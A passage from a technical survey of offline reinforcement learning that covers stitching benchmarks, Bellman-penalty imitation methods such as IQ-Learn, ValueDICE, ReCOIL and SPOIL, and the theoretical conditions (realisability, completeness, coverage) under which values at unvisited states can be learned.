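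*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) proves that if a policy chooses actions by minimising a quasimetric and is optimal for every pair of states closer than some distance $c$, it is optimal for every pair. The policy can treat a goal twice as far away as if it were aiming for a waypoint along the route, so it is optimal for those goals too. Repeating the argument doubles the distance each time until it covers every pair. The proof requires the policy to be optimal for short trips from every state, and Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude completely unseen states. The result therefore covers new journeys through known rooms but not the absent room F.

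In practice, the success rate falls as goals get farther away, and Myers and colleagues write $\eta$ for the fraction that remains when the distance doubles. On a simple navigation task, $\eta$ was about 0.5 for CRL with an ordinary Euclidean distance and about 0.8 for CMD-1, a similar method with a quasimetric network. If these rates held over three doublings, CRL would keep about 13% of its success rate and CMD-1 about 51%. After training on goals within 10 metres, CMD-1 also lost less with distance than CRL in a maze with a simulated four-legged ant and in a humanoid task.

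They also measured the Bellman errors of two versions of CRL, neither of which was trained with a Bellman loss. The version that generalised better to distant goals had the lower Bellman error throughout training. A suitable network structure can therefore make values more consistent with the Bellman equation without bootstrapping, although values with a low Bellman error can still be wrong.

In the box experiments, replacing CRL's distance with a quasimetric slowed learning, lowered success and widened the gap between training and test on Few-to-Many with three boxes. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the task. Every move can be undone, so the distance is the same in both directions and a quasimetric's ability to represent asymmetric distances has no use.

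### Stitching from fixed datasets

The benchmark *OGBench* (2024) tests these ideas offline. Its "stitch" datasets contain only trips of at most four cells through a maze, and the agent may need to combine up to eight of them to reach a test goal. GCIQL and GCIVL in the table are TD methods, and QRL learns a quasimetric. HIQL uses the same value function as GCIVL but adds a high-level policy that picks intermediate targets for a low-level policy.

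| Maze | Cloning | CRL | GCIQL | GCIVL | QRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 23% | 0% | 21% | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| Point, large | 7% | 0% | 31% | 12% | 84% | 13% |
| Point, random teleporters | 31% | 4% | 25% | 44% | 9% | 34% |
| Ant, medium | 45% | 53% | 29% | 44% | 59% | 94% |
| Ant, large | 3% | 11% | 7% | 18% | 18% | 67% |
| Humanoid, medium | 29% | 36% | 12% | 12% | 18% | 88% |
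| Ant from images, medium | 67% | 69% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 87% |

CRL almost never succeeded in the point mazes, which are the simplest to control. With longer training trajectories, it succeeded 29% of the time in the same medium maze and 39% in the same large maze, so it probably failed with the shorter ones because it could not stitch them together. Network generalisation was not enough to replace Bellman updates or a quasimetric in these mazes.

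The pattern changes when the body is harder to control or the observations are images. In the medium ant maze, CRL beat GCIQL and GCIVL, and even cloning reached 45%. With images, cloning and CRL did far better than GCIQL and GCIVL. But these two TD methods also did badly from images when the training trajectories were long, at 11% and 22% against CRL's 94%, so an inability to stitch is not the main reason they failed in the last row.

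HIQL's results show why success rates are an imperfect measure of a value function. In the medium ant maze, its two-level policy raised success from GCIVL's 44% to 94% using the same kind of values. The TD values must have contained much of the information needed for stitching that GCIVL's single policy failed to use.

QRL, which uses the quasimetric approach, fell to 9% with random teleporters, probably because it is designed to find shortest paths and a random teleporter has no fixed destination. The inequality between shortest-path lengths is a poor guide when the same action can lead either towards the goal or to a dead end.

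More recent offline methods differ on whether to keep bootstrapping. *VPFlow* (2026) trains values directly on the discounted number of steps between two states on the same trajectory, on the grounds that TD is less suited to large datasets. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) prefers TD because its training targets are less noisy. On one group of simulated robot tasks, TD scored 0.87 for the consistency of its estimates over time, and Monte Carlo scored 0.24. However, TD's estimates were not more accurate, since Monte Carlo's mean squared error was equal or lower on all four groups of tasks.

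Other methods combine the two. Zheng and colleagues train a quasimetric network on targets that look a random number of steps ahead:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{k}\,e^{-d(s_{t+k},\,g)}\big].$$

Here $s_{t+k}$ is the state that the recorded trajectory reached $k$ steps later. The target still contains an estimate, so the method still bootstraps, but over more steps than ordinary TD. They report that one-step targets alone were not enough to learn good distances. Their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps, and it let a real robot arm combine skills from an offline dataset of camera images.

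Jeon and Lee use separate training objectives for learning within a trajectory and for joining different trajectories. The first splits a recorded trajectory at its midpoint $w$ and trains the value of the whole towards the product $V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$. This recovers only the length of the route the recorded agent took. The second takes goals from anywhere in the dataset and raises $V(s_t,g)$ towards $\gamma^n V(s_{t+n},g)$, which can find a shorter route made from several trajectories. Together, the two objectives raised the best average success rate on five of *OGBench*'s hardest tasks from 55% to 64%. Removing either one reduced performance, so bootstrapping across trajectories still helped beyond learning from the recorded routes, even with a modern network.

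## What a Bellman constraint adds when only demonstrations are available

The offline datasets used to test stitching contain many trips through each part of a maze, but an imitation learner may have only a few expert demonstrations, with no rewards, no other transitions and no chance to act in the environment. In Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, the Bellman equation did not help an agent trained only on demonstrations to land from a new starting position. However, several later papers report that value learning outperforms behavioural cloning in this setting.

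### The IQ-Learn objective

The best known of these methods comes from Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*. They start from the inverse soft Bellman operator, which turns a Q-function into the reward that it implies:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

If the policy is proportional to $\exp(Q)$, then $V^\pi$ is the soft value and the operator gives the implied reward $R_Q$ from the earlier discussion of Bellman penalties.

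Inverse reinforcement learning usually alternates between two models. One proposes a reward under which the expert does better than the current policy, and the other improves the policy under that reward. Garg and colleagues need only one model, because a Q-function determines both a reward and a policy. With a squared penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[R_Q(s,a)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[R_Q(s,a)^2\big].$$

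The first term is the expert's average reward. The second is the average reward of the learner's own policy, plus a bonus for randomness. Measuring the second term directly would require running the policy, but it can be calculated from the soft value of the starting states. Garg and colleagues call the method "dynamics-aware" because $R_Q$, unlike the cloning loss, depends on the next state.

### What remains of the objective offline

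Garg and colleagues found that estimating the second term from the recorded starting states led to overfitting. They estimated it from all the expert's transitions instead, using the identity

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The expectation on the right gives a state visited at step $t$ a weight proportional to $\gamma^t$. The later values therefore cancel, as in the derivation of SQIL, leaving only the starting value. The identity holds for any function $V$ and any policy's trajectories.

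Substituting it into the first two terms of the objective removes the next state altogether:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big].$$

Since $Q(s,a) - V(s) = \log\pi(a|s)$, the right-hand side is the likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises. Without the penalty, offline IQ-Learn is cloning. With it, the loss is

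$$L_{\text{offline}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

The paper gives the same loss, with $Q - V$ in place of the log-probability, and notes that it resembles regularised cloning. This loss is Reddy and colleagues' loss without the imitator's own transitions. Only the penalty depends on the dynamics, and the penalty applies only to demonstrated transitions.

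Even at those transitions, the penalty may have no effect on the policy. Cloning leaves the overall level of the Q-values at each state free, and a learner with a table can use that freedom to satisfy the penalty. Suppose a clone in the building walks east with a probability of 97% in rooms A, B and C, and otherwise turns south. The exit is worth 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Choosing

$$V(C) = -\log 0.97 \approx 0.030, \qquad V(B) = 0.9\,V(C) + 0.030 \approx 0.058, \qquad V(A) = 0.9\,V(B) + 0.030 \approx 0.083$$

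makes the implied reward of every demonstrated step zero without changing the clone's probabilities. The Q-value of turning south from B is then $0.058 + \log 0.03 \approx -3.45$, whatever lies beyond that door.

This works in the tabular case for any policy, if the expert always takes the same action in a given state and each action has a deterministic outcome. For a stochastic expert, the penalty can matter. If two actions lead from one state to the same next state, zero implied rewards would make them equally likely, even if the expert chose the first nine times out of ten. The Bellman equation then moves the policy away from the recorded frequencies at a demonstrated state, and still provides no information about unvisited states.

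In a neural network, a penalty at demonstrated transitions can also change the policy elsewhere. The derivation does not show whether this change improves the policy.

### IQ-Learn's offline results

Garg and colleagues tested offline learning on three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and Lunar Lander. Each learner received 1 to 15 expert trajectories. With one trajectory, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot, came close on CartPole, and outperformed cloning and the other methods on all three tasks.

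To make the tasks harder, the researchers kept only every twentieth step of the CartPole and Acrobot trajectories, and every fifth step for Lunar Lander. If each retained step comes with its own next state, that state will rarely be the start of another retained step. Almost every next state would then be an edge state, as in Fujimoto and colleagues' noisy datasets, so any advantage over cloning would depend on the network.

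Another test used a simulated arm that has to reach a target placed in a new position each episode. The expert's average return was about 990.

| Demonstrations | IQ-Learn offline | IQ-Learn with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.4 | 271.3 |
| 5 | 120.1 | 485.1 |
| 10 | 210.6 | 545.0 |
| 20 | 325.0 | 734.9 |

Cloning scored 325.2 with 50 demonstrations, and offline IQ-Learn reached the same return with 20. That is a useful reduction in data, but both returns are only a third of the expert's. When IQ-Learn could also interact with the environment, its return with 20 demonstrations more than doubled.

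Garg and colleagues also repeated the Lunar Lander test with a new starting position, near the top left of the screen. As in Reddy and colleagues' version, the demonstrations contained no transitions from the new starting region. Offline, IQ-Learn failed, and the lander typically flew out of the frame. When it could interact with the environment and had 10 demonstrations, it learned to fly the lander sideways to the usual starting area and then land as the expert did, with an average return of 250.

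The paper's simplest illustration of dynamics awareness has the same limitation. One action leads at random to either of two states, and the single demonstration visits only the first. The second state offers a way back to the first, but a cloned policy has no data on what to do there. Over 100 steps, cloning scored about 54, while IQ-Learn and SQIL scored 100. Both of those methods interacted with the environment, so they could discover the way back, which the demonstration doesn't show.

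### Regularisation as an alternative explanation

An earlier method, ValueDICE, was also reported to outperform cloning offline. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced it to make the imitator visit states and actions as often as the expert does, using a Q-function and no explicit reward. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined where its advantage came from.

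Offline, with one expert trajectory, they write the ValueDICE objective as

$$J(\pi,\nu) = \log\sum_{t}\exp\big(\nu(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\nu(s_{t+1},\pi)\big) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \nu(s_t,\pi).$$

The function $\nu$ serves as Q, and $\nu(s,\pi)$ is its average over the policy's actions at $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise $J$ and adjusts $\nu$ to lower it. Every state in the formula comes from the expert's trajectory, so the objective does not constrain the policy in any other state.

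Li and colleagues prove that in the tabular case with $\gamma = 0$, the cloned policy is one of the optimal solutions. If the policy sometimes takes an action the expert did not, raising $\nu$ for that action lowers the last term without limit, so the policy does best by copying the expert. They expect the same result for positive discount factors but do not prove it. They also study a related method that minimises the total absolute difference between the two visitation distributions. For one demonstration and a finite task length, they prove that cloning is this method's only optimum.

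Their experiments used one complete trajectory in several simulated locomotion tasks. An ordinary clone did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. Adding a little weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, fixed this. The clone then performed as well as ValueDICE and close to the expert. ValueDICE's code already included another regulariser, and ValueDICE performed poorly when it was removed. Even with $\gamma = 0$, which removes the next state from the objective, ValueDICE could outperform the unregularised clone.

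These results suggest another explanation for an experiment by Garg and colleagues. They trained IQ-Learn offline on one CartPole trajectory. Training was stable with $\gamma = 0.99$, but with $\gamma = 0$ returns fell sharply as training continued. They concluded that the dynamics helped. But Li and colleagues also saw returns fall during training in a clone that was overfitting, so the next-state term may have acted mainly as a regulariser. Adding weight decay to the $\gamma = 0$ version would help distinguish the two explanations.

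The locomotion tasks are also a weak test of behaviour at unvisited states. Their transitions are almost deterministic and their starting positions vary little, so a clone that accurately copies one complete trajectory seldom leaves it. In the tabular setting with deterministic transitions, Li and colleagues give an upper bound on the clone's loss that grows as $|S|H/m$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $H$ the task length and $m$ the number of trajectories. The corresponding bound for random transitions grows as $|S|H^2/m$, because even a clone that copies the demonstrations perfectly can end up by chance in a state that the data do not cover.

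They also restate a limit on every offline algorithm that has only expert data. Given $n$ recorded state-action pairs, there is always some environment with a deterministic expert where the algorithm's loss is at least of the order of

$$\min\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{|S|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,n}\Big).$$

Cloning achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. A Bellman constraint therefore cannot give a substantially better guarantee for all environments unless the learner has more data or can assume more about the problem.

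### What a penalty on other transitions would add

The squared penalty has a clearer role when the imitator can act. With the penalty applied only to the expert's transitions and $\lambda = 1/4$, IQ-Learn's optimal implied reward for a given policy is $2(1 - \rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ measure how often the imitator and the expert visit a state-action pair. If the imitator visits a pair ten times as often as the expert, the reward is −18, and it keeps falling without limit as the ratio grows. Garg and colleagues' implementation for continuous control applied the penalty to the imitator's transitions too, which made training more stable.

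Al-Hafez and colleagues explain why this helps. When the penalty covers an equal mixture of the two kinds of transition, the best implied reward becomes

$$r^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $c$ is the penalty's weight. With $c = 1$, the reward always lies between −1 and 1, and the pair in the example gets about −0.82. A pair that the expert never visits gets −1, so the imitator has a reason to leave such states. However, the imitator has to run in the environment to supply its half of the mixture.

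A fixed dataset of other people's behaviour could take its place. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) show in *Dual RL* that IQ-Learn is a special case of a broader family of methods, with the reward set to zero and the expert's data as the only reference. IQ-Learn has no natural way to use other transitions. Earlier methods included them by training a classifier to estimate the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_S$, where $\rho_S$ measures visits in the supplementary data, and using the ratio's logarithm as a reward. A pair ten times as common in the expert's data earns a reward of about 2.3. The ratio is infinite for any pair that the expert visited but the supplementary data lack, so these methods assume that the supplementary data cover everything the expert did. Errors in the classifier also affect the values learned from its rewards.

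Sikchi and colleagues' method, ReCOIL, avoids both the classifier and this coverage assumption. It mixes the same supplementary data into both sides of the comparison and tries to match

$$\beta\rho_\pi + (1-\beta)\rho_S \quad\text{to}\quad \beta\rho_E + (1-\beta)\rho_S,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the imitator or the expert. The two mixtures are equal only when the imitator matches the expert. If the method measures the mismatch with the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared relative differences, the telescoping identity reduces the loss for Q to

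$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s,\pi)\big] + \frac{1}{4}\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[R_Q^2\big] + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[R_Q^2\big]\Big).$$

Here $R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[Q(s',\pi)]$, and $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average Q-value of the policy's actions. The first term raises the Q-values of the expert's actions above those of the policy's actions. The last term applies the Bellman penalty to transitions that the expert never made.

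In the building, the penalty would now apply to the wanderer's two steps from D, but the value of the edge room E would still be unknown.

Sikchi and colleagues report near-expert performance from ReCOIL on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, including locomotion tasks where methods that relied on the coverage assumption failed. Even without that assumption in its objective, ReCOIL still needs supplementary transitions that lead towards demonstrated states. The implied rewards for supplementary transitions are zero, so if none of them lead there, the imitator has no reason to prefer one to another. Watson and colleagues blamed a similar lack of overlap when every method they tested failed with supplementary data.

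### Assuming structure in the environment

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, return to the case with demonstrations alone and replace the missing transitions with an assumption about the environment. They begin with an exact formula for how much worse the learner does than the expert:

$$\rho(\pi_E) - \rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\big],$$

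where $\rho$ is the expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The average runs only over the expert's states, but $Q^\pi$ includes everything the learner would do afterwards. If the learner might turn south from B, $Q^\pi(B,\text{south})$ depends on its behaviour in D.

The learner cannot compute $Q^\pi$ because it knows neither the rewards nor the dynamics. Moulin and colleagues therefore choose a policy that does well against every function $Q$ in some class that contains $Q^\pi$:

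$$\rho(\pi_E) - \rho(\pi) \le \max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi)\big].$$

They point out that the expression being maximised is IQ-Learn's objective without the bonus for randomness or the reward penalty. This expression contains no next state.

If the class contains every possible table, any departure from the expert's actions could be arbitrarily costly, so the safest policy is a clone. Moulin and colleagues assume a smaller class. For every policy, the Q-function must be a weighted sum of $d$ features that the learner knows in advance:

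$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \langle \varphi(s,a), \theta^\pi\rangle.$$

The learner then needs to match only the expert's average features, which may not require matching its actions. One of the paper's examples has a single state and five actions, whose feature values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The reward is an unknown multiple of the feature. The expert chooses each of the two extreme actions about 47% of the time. Its average feature value is 0, so a learner that picks actions uniformly at random earns the same expected reward without reproducing the expert's behaviour.

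The algorithm, SPOIL, alternates between two steps. It first finds the function in the class that makes the expert look best relative to the current policy. It then multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta Q)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After a set number of rounds, it returns one of the policies it has produced, chosen at random.

To bring the expected shortfall in $\rho$ below a small multiple of $\varepsilon$, SPOIL needs a number of expert samples of the order of

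$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The expert's policy can be arbitrarily complicated and can even depend on the history. For general function classes the requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the permitted shortfall takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times in the linear case.

This guarantee depends mainly on the assumption. A table with one feature for every state-action pair also satisfies it. In the paper's first experiment, with 500 states and 1,000 actions, a table would need 500,000 features, but the researchers built the environment so that 7 were enough. The guarantee covers the policy's return but not the accuracy of the learned values. SPOIL's Q-functions are worst-case tests of the policy, so their values at unvisited states may not be close to the true ones.

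In that experiment, SPOIL did well with both a simple expert and a neural-network expert trained to behave like the simple one. Cloning did much worse with the second expert, even though its policy class contained that expert and the cloned policy fitted the recorded actions almost perfectly. Moulin and colleagues expect cloning to do better than SPOIL when the expert is simple and the environment is complex.

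They also compared a neural-network version of SPOIL with IQ-Learn on CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, using Garg and colleagues' expert data and thinning the trajectories in the same way. The two methods performed about equally well, and SPOIL outperformed behavioural cloning. Since SPOIL's loss for Q contains no next state, this suggests that the Bellman penalty contributed little to IQ-Learn's offline advantage on these tasks. The comparison used the best policy each method found, so it would not reveal differences in stability late in training.

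### Environments shaped like trees

Moulin and colleagues mention language as a case where the environment's structure is known. A language model's state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is that text with the token added. The dynamics are therefore known even for texts that nobody has written. But the states form a tree, because adding tokens can never make two different texts of the same length identical.

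Suppose one demonstration begins "the film was" and another begins "the movie was", and both continue with "excellent". A tabular value function treats "the film was excellent" and "the movie was excellent" as separate states. A Bellman update at "the film was" uses only the continuations of that exact text, so the second demonstration doesn't change its estimated value. Different texts never lead to the same state, so TD and Monte Carlo give identical estimates, as in Cheikhi and Russo's case of trajectories that never meet.

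Recovery from mistakes is different too. The car on the verge could return to the road, but after a wrong token, no later token can restore a demonstrated text. The learner can still apply the Bellman penalty to undemonstrated continuations, since it knows where they lead. Suppose that all texts have the same length, finished texts are worth 0 and there are $N$ possible tokens. With zero rewards, the soft value of any undemonstrated text with $k$ tokens left is

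$$V_k = \log N + \gamma V_{k-1}, \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

This value depends only on the number of tokens left. After a mistake, every next token therefore has the same Q-value, and the policy chooses among them uniformly at random.

A neural network can generalise from "the film was" to "the movie was" if it represents them similarly, because training on one then changes its predictions for the other. It may also represent a text with a small mistake much like the correct version, and so continue it sensibly. In both cases the network's representations connect the texts, and the Bellman equation can then spread the resulting values only to the earlier texts that lead to them.

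## Which assumptions make values at unvisited states learnable

A function class can link states that no recorded transition connects, and one parameter is enough to do it. Suppose a learner estimates values as $V(s) = \theta\,\varphi(s)$, where the feature $\varphi$ is 1 at state $s_0$ and 0.5 at state $s_1$. The dataset contains a single transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$ with a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The Bellman equation for that transition is

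$$\theta = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5\,\theta,$$

so $\theta = 1/0.55 \approx 1.82$ and $V(s_1) \approx 0.91$. Nothing in the data shows what happens after $s_1$, which is an edge state, and a table could give it any value. The class allows only functions that make $s_1$ worth half as much as $s_0$, and this ratio supplies the missing equation. If $s_1$ is really worth 0, then $s_0$ is worth 1 and no choice of $\theta$ gives both values. The learner then overestimates $s_0$ by 0.82 and $s_1$ by 0.91, with a Bellman error of zero at the recorded transition.

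Even a class that contains the true values may not determine them. If the feature of $s_1$ were $1/0.9$ and the recorded reward were 0, the equation would become $\theta = \theta$, which holds for any $\theta$, so the class would allow every false solution in Fujimoto and colleagues' two-state example.

### Realisability, completeness and coverage

Let $F$ be the set of functions that the learner can represent, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of recorded state-action pairs. The Bellman update for a policy $\pi$ turns a function $f$ into

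$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[f(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the policy's actions at $s'$. The three standard conditions are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Realisability:}\quad & Q^\pi \in F\\
\text{Bellman completeness:}\quad & \mathcal{T}^\pi f \in F \ \text{ for every } f \in F\\
\text{Coverage:}\quad & \nu(s,a) \le C\,\mu(s,a) \ \text{ for every } (s,a) \text{ and every admissible } \nu.
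\end{aligned}$$

A distribution $\nu$ is admissible if some policy produces it at some step. With $C = 16$, a state-action pair that a policy visits 16% of the time makes up at least 1% of the data. Some results need coverage of only one policy.

The opening example shows that a class can be realisable without being complete. Suppose the run ends after $s_1$ with a reward of 0.91. The true values are then 1.82 at $s_0$ and 0.91 at $s_1$, so the class is realisable. But applying the Bellman update to the function with $\theta = 0$ gives 1 at $s_0$ and 0.91 at $s_1$, and no $\theta$ produces that pair, so the class is not complete. Coverage also fails, because the policy visits $s_1$ and the data contain no transition from it.

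Enlarging a function class can't hurt realisability, but it can break completeness. A class containing only $Q^\pi$ is complete because the Bellman update leaves $Q^\pi$ unchanged. Adding a function whose update lies outside the enlarged class makes it incomplete. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) stress in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* that a richer class can violate completeness more severely. Using a larger network therefore does not guarantee completeness.

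### How completeness and coverage bound the error

In each round, FQE fits a new function $f_{k+1}$ to targets computed from the previous one, $f_k$. At a given state and action, these targets average $(\mathcal{T}^\pi f_k)(s,a)$. Completeness puts this average inside the class, so each round is an ordinary regression problem whose correct answer is available. With $n$ samples, the error satisfies

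$$\lVert f_{k+1} - \mathcal{T}^\pi f_k\rVert_\mu \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \text{ of the order of } V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log|F|}{n}}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\mu$ is the root mean square over the data distribution, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. $|F|$ is the number of functions in the class, so infinite classes need another measure of size.

A coverage assumption extends this bound to the states that the policy visits. If no pair is more than $C$ times as likely under $\nu$ as under $\mu$, the mean squared error under $\nu$ is at most $C$ times the error under $\mu$, so the root mean squared error under $\nu$ is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$.

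The true value function satisfies $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q^\pi = Q^\pi$, so the new value error is at most the regression error plus the discounted old value error one step later:

$$\lVert f_{k+1} - Q^\pi\rVert_\nu \le \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \gamma\,\lVert f_k - Q^\pi\rVert_{\nu'},$$

where $\nu'$ is the distribution that follows $\nu$ under the policy. Coverage holds for $\nu'$ as well, so the same inequality applies to $f_k$, then to $f_{k-1}$ and so on. After $K$ rounds,

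$$\lVert f_K - Q^\pi\rVert_\nu \le \frac{\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K V_{\max}.$$

With $C = 16$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term is 4. If the reward at each step is at most 1, values can be as high as 100.

The number of states does not appear in this bound. With 10,000 samples from an environment with a million states, at least 99% of the states have no recorded transition, but the estimates are still accurate on average over the states that the policy visits. Those unrecorded states had some chance of being sampled. The bound does not cover states with probability zero under $\mu$, such as the absent room F, and it does not guarantee an accurate estimate for any individual state.

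Completeness is the least natural of these conditions, since ordinary regression needs nothing like it. But *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) conjectured that no algorithm could succeed with realisability and coverage alone.

### Good features without good coverage

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied a weaker kind of coverage. Tasks last $H$ steps, and every policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The data may omit some states, but the recorded feature vectors spread as evenly as possible over all $d$ directions. Least squares would learn the values easily from such data in a one-step task, but they prove that for $H$ steps every algorithm needs at least on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value to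 within a constant.

The construction has $m = d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step. One action leads from any state to the special state at the next step, and the other leads from each ordinary state to its counterpart there. The feature vector of a special state is the sum of the ordinary states' vectors for the first action, divided by $\sqrt{m}$. Those ordinary states all have the same value for that action, so linearity makes the special state's value $\sqrt{m}$ times as large. Values therefore grow by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ with each step back from the end.

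The data cover only the ordinary states, which give no reward until the last step. The reward at that step is randomly 1 or −1, with a mean of either 0 or $m^{-H/2}$. A policy starting in the first special state has a value of 0 if the mean is 0, and a value of 1 if the mean is $m^{-H/2}$. With 8 features and 10 steps, the learner must distinguish a mean reward of 0 from one of 1/1,024, which takes about a million samples. With 20 steps, it takes about a trillion.

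This environment has only five states per step, so its size does not cause the difficulty. The special states, apart from the starting state, are edge states. Realisability determines their values, as in the opening example, but each application of the linear rule doubles the sampling error when $m = 4$.

With completeness, or with data close enough to the policy's own distribution at every step, the number of samples no longer has to grow exponentially. The hard environment is realisable but not complete. If a learner values the next special state at $v$, a Bellman update gives every ordinary state the value $v$ for the first action. Linearity then requires the value $\sqrt{m}\,v$ at the current special state, but the update produces that value only when $v$ is exactly right.

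### Hidden states with equal values

That result leaves Chen and Jiang's conjecture open because the special states are missing from the data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021), with a coverage coefficient of at most 16 and a class of only two functions.

In their construction, only the first action matters. Action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden "planted" subset of a large set of intermediate states. From a planted state, the agent moves either to X, which pays 1 at every later step, or to Y, which pays nothing. From an unplanted state, it moves to Z or Y. The reward in Z makes planted and unplanted states equally valuable. The environment belongs to one of two families:

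| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of intermediate states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

All intermediate states appear equally often in the data. In both families, 1/8 of the recorded transitions from these states lead to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y. The data contain no transitions out of Z, so they don't reveal its reward. This does not violate coverage, because no policy can reach Z.

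The records do show some of the states that action 2 leads to. If the learner also had transitions out of those states, it could count how often they led to X, but in a large state space the two sets of records almost never overlap. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states, to avoid losing a constant fraction of the maximum return.

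Removing the states that no policy can reach from the data would make this problem easy. Every remaining intermediate state would be planted, and the share of moves to X would identify the family. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the problem over-coverage. They also prove a version of the result for data that policies could have collected, in which the number of samples must grow either polynomially with $S$ or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective length of the task.

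Completeness fails here because of the planted subset. Applying the Bellman update in Family 1 to the value function of Family 2 gives planted states a third of the value of unplanted states. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible planted subset, so $\log|F|$ would grow in proportion to $S$.

The construction also depends on random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, realisability and coverage are enough for minimising the Bellman error to succeed. BRM failed in Fujimoto and colleagues' deterministic simulator, but this is consistent with the result because their noisy datasets did not cover the target policy's actions.

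### Comparing candidate functions in pairs

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, had already found a way to do without completeness by demanding better coverage. Their method compares candidate functions two at a time. For candidates $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, it groups together all the state-action pairs on which each candidate is nearly constant, and treats every group as one entry in a table. If either candidate is the true optimal value function, this table can represent it, and Bellman updates on a table of groups are stable. The score of a candidate is its worst result over all comparisons:

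$$\text{loss}(Q_i) = \max_j\,\lVert Q_i - \mathcal{T}_{ij}Q_i\rVert_\mu,$$

where $\mathcal{T}_{ij}$ applies the Bellman update and then averages the result within each group. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the simplest guarantee. If the candidates include the true function and every state-action pair has some probability in the data, only the true function has a loss of zero.

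For a finite sample, Xie and Jiang need a condition on individual transitions:

$$P(s'|s,a) \le C\,\mu(s') \quad\text{for all } s, a \text{ and } s'.$$

Any state that can follow another must therefore make up some share of the data, so the condition rules out edge states. State Z in the planted example violates it. The condition is also hard to meet when outcomes are predictable, because a next state that follows with certainty must make up at least $1/C$ of the data. A deterministic environment can therefore have at most $C$ such states.

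The method also takes a lot of computation, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. It is practical for choosing among 15 trained value functions but not for training a network, which would mean comparing every pair of functions the network can represent.

### Whole trajectories

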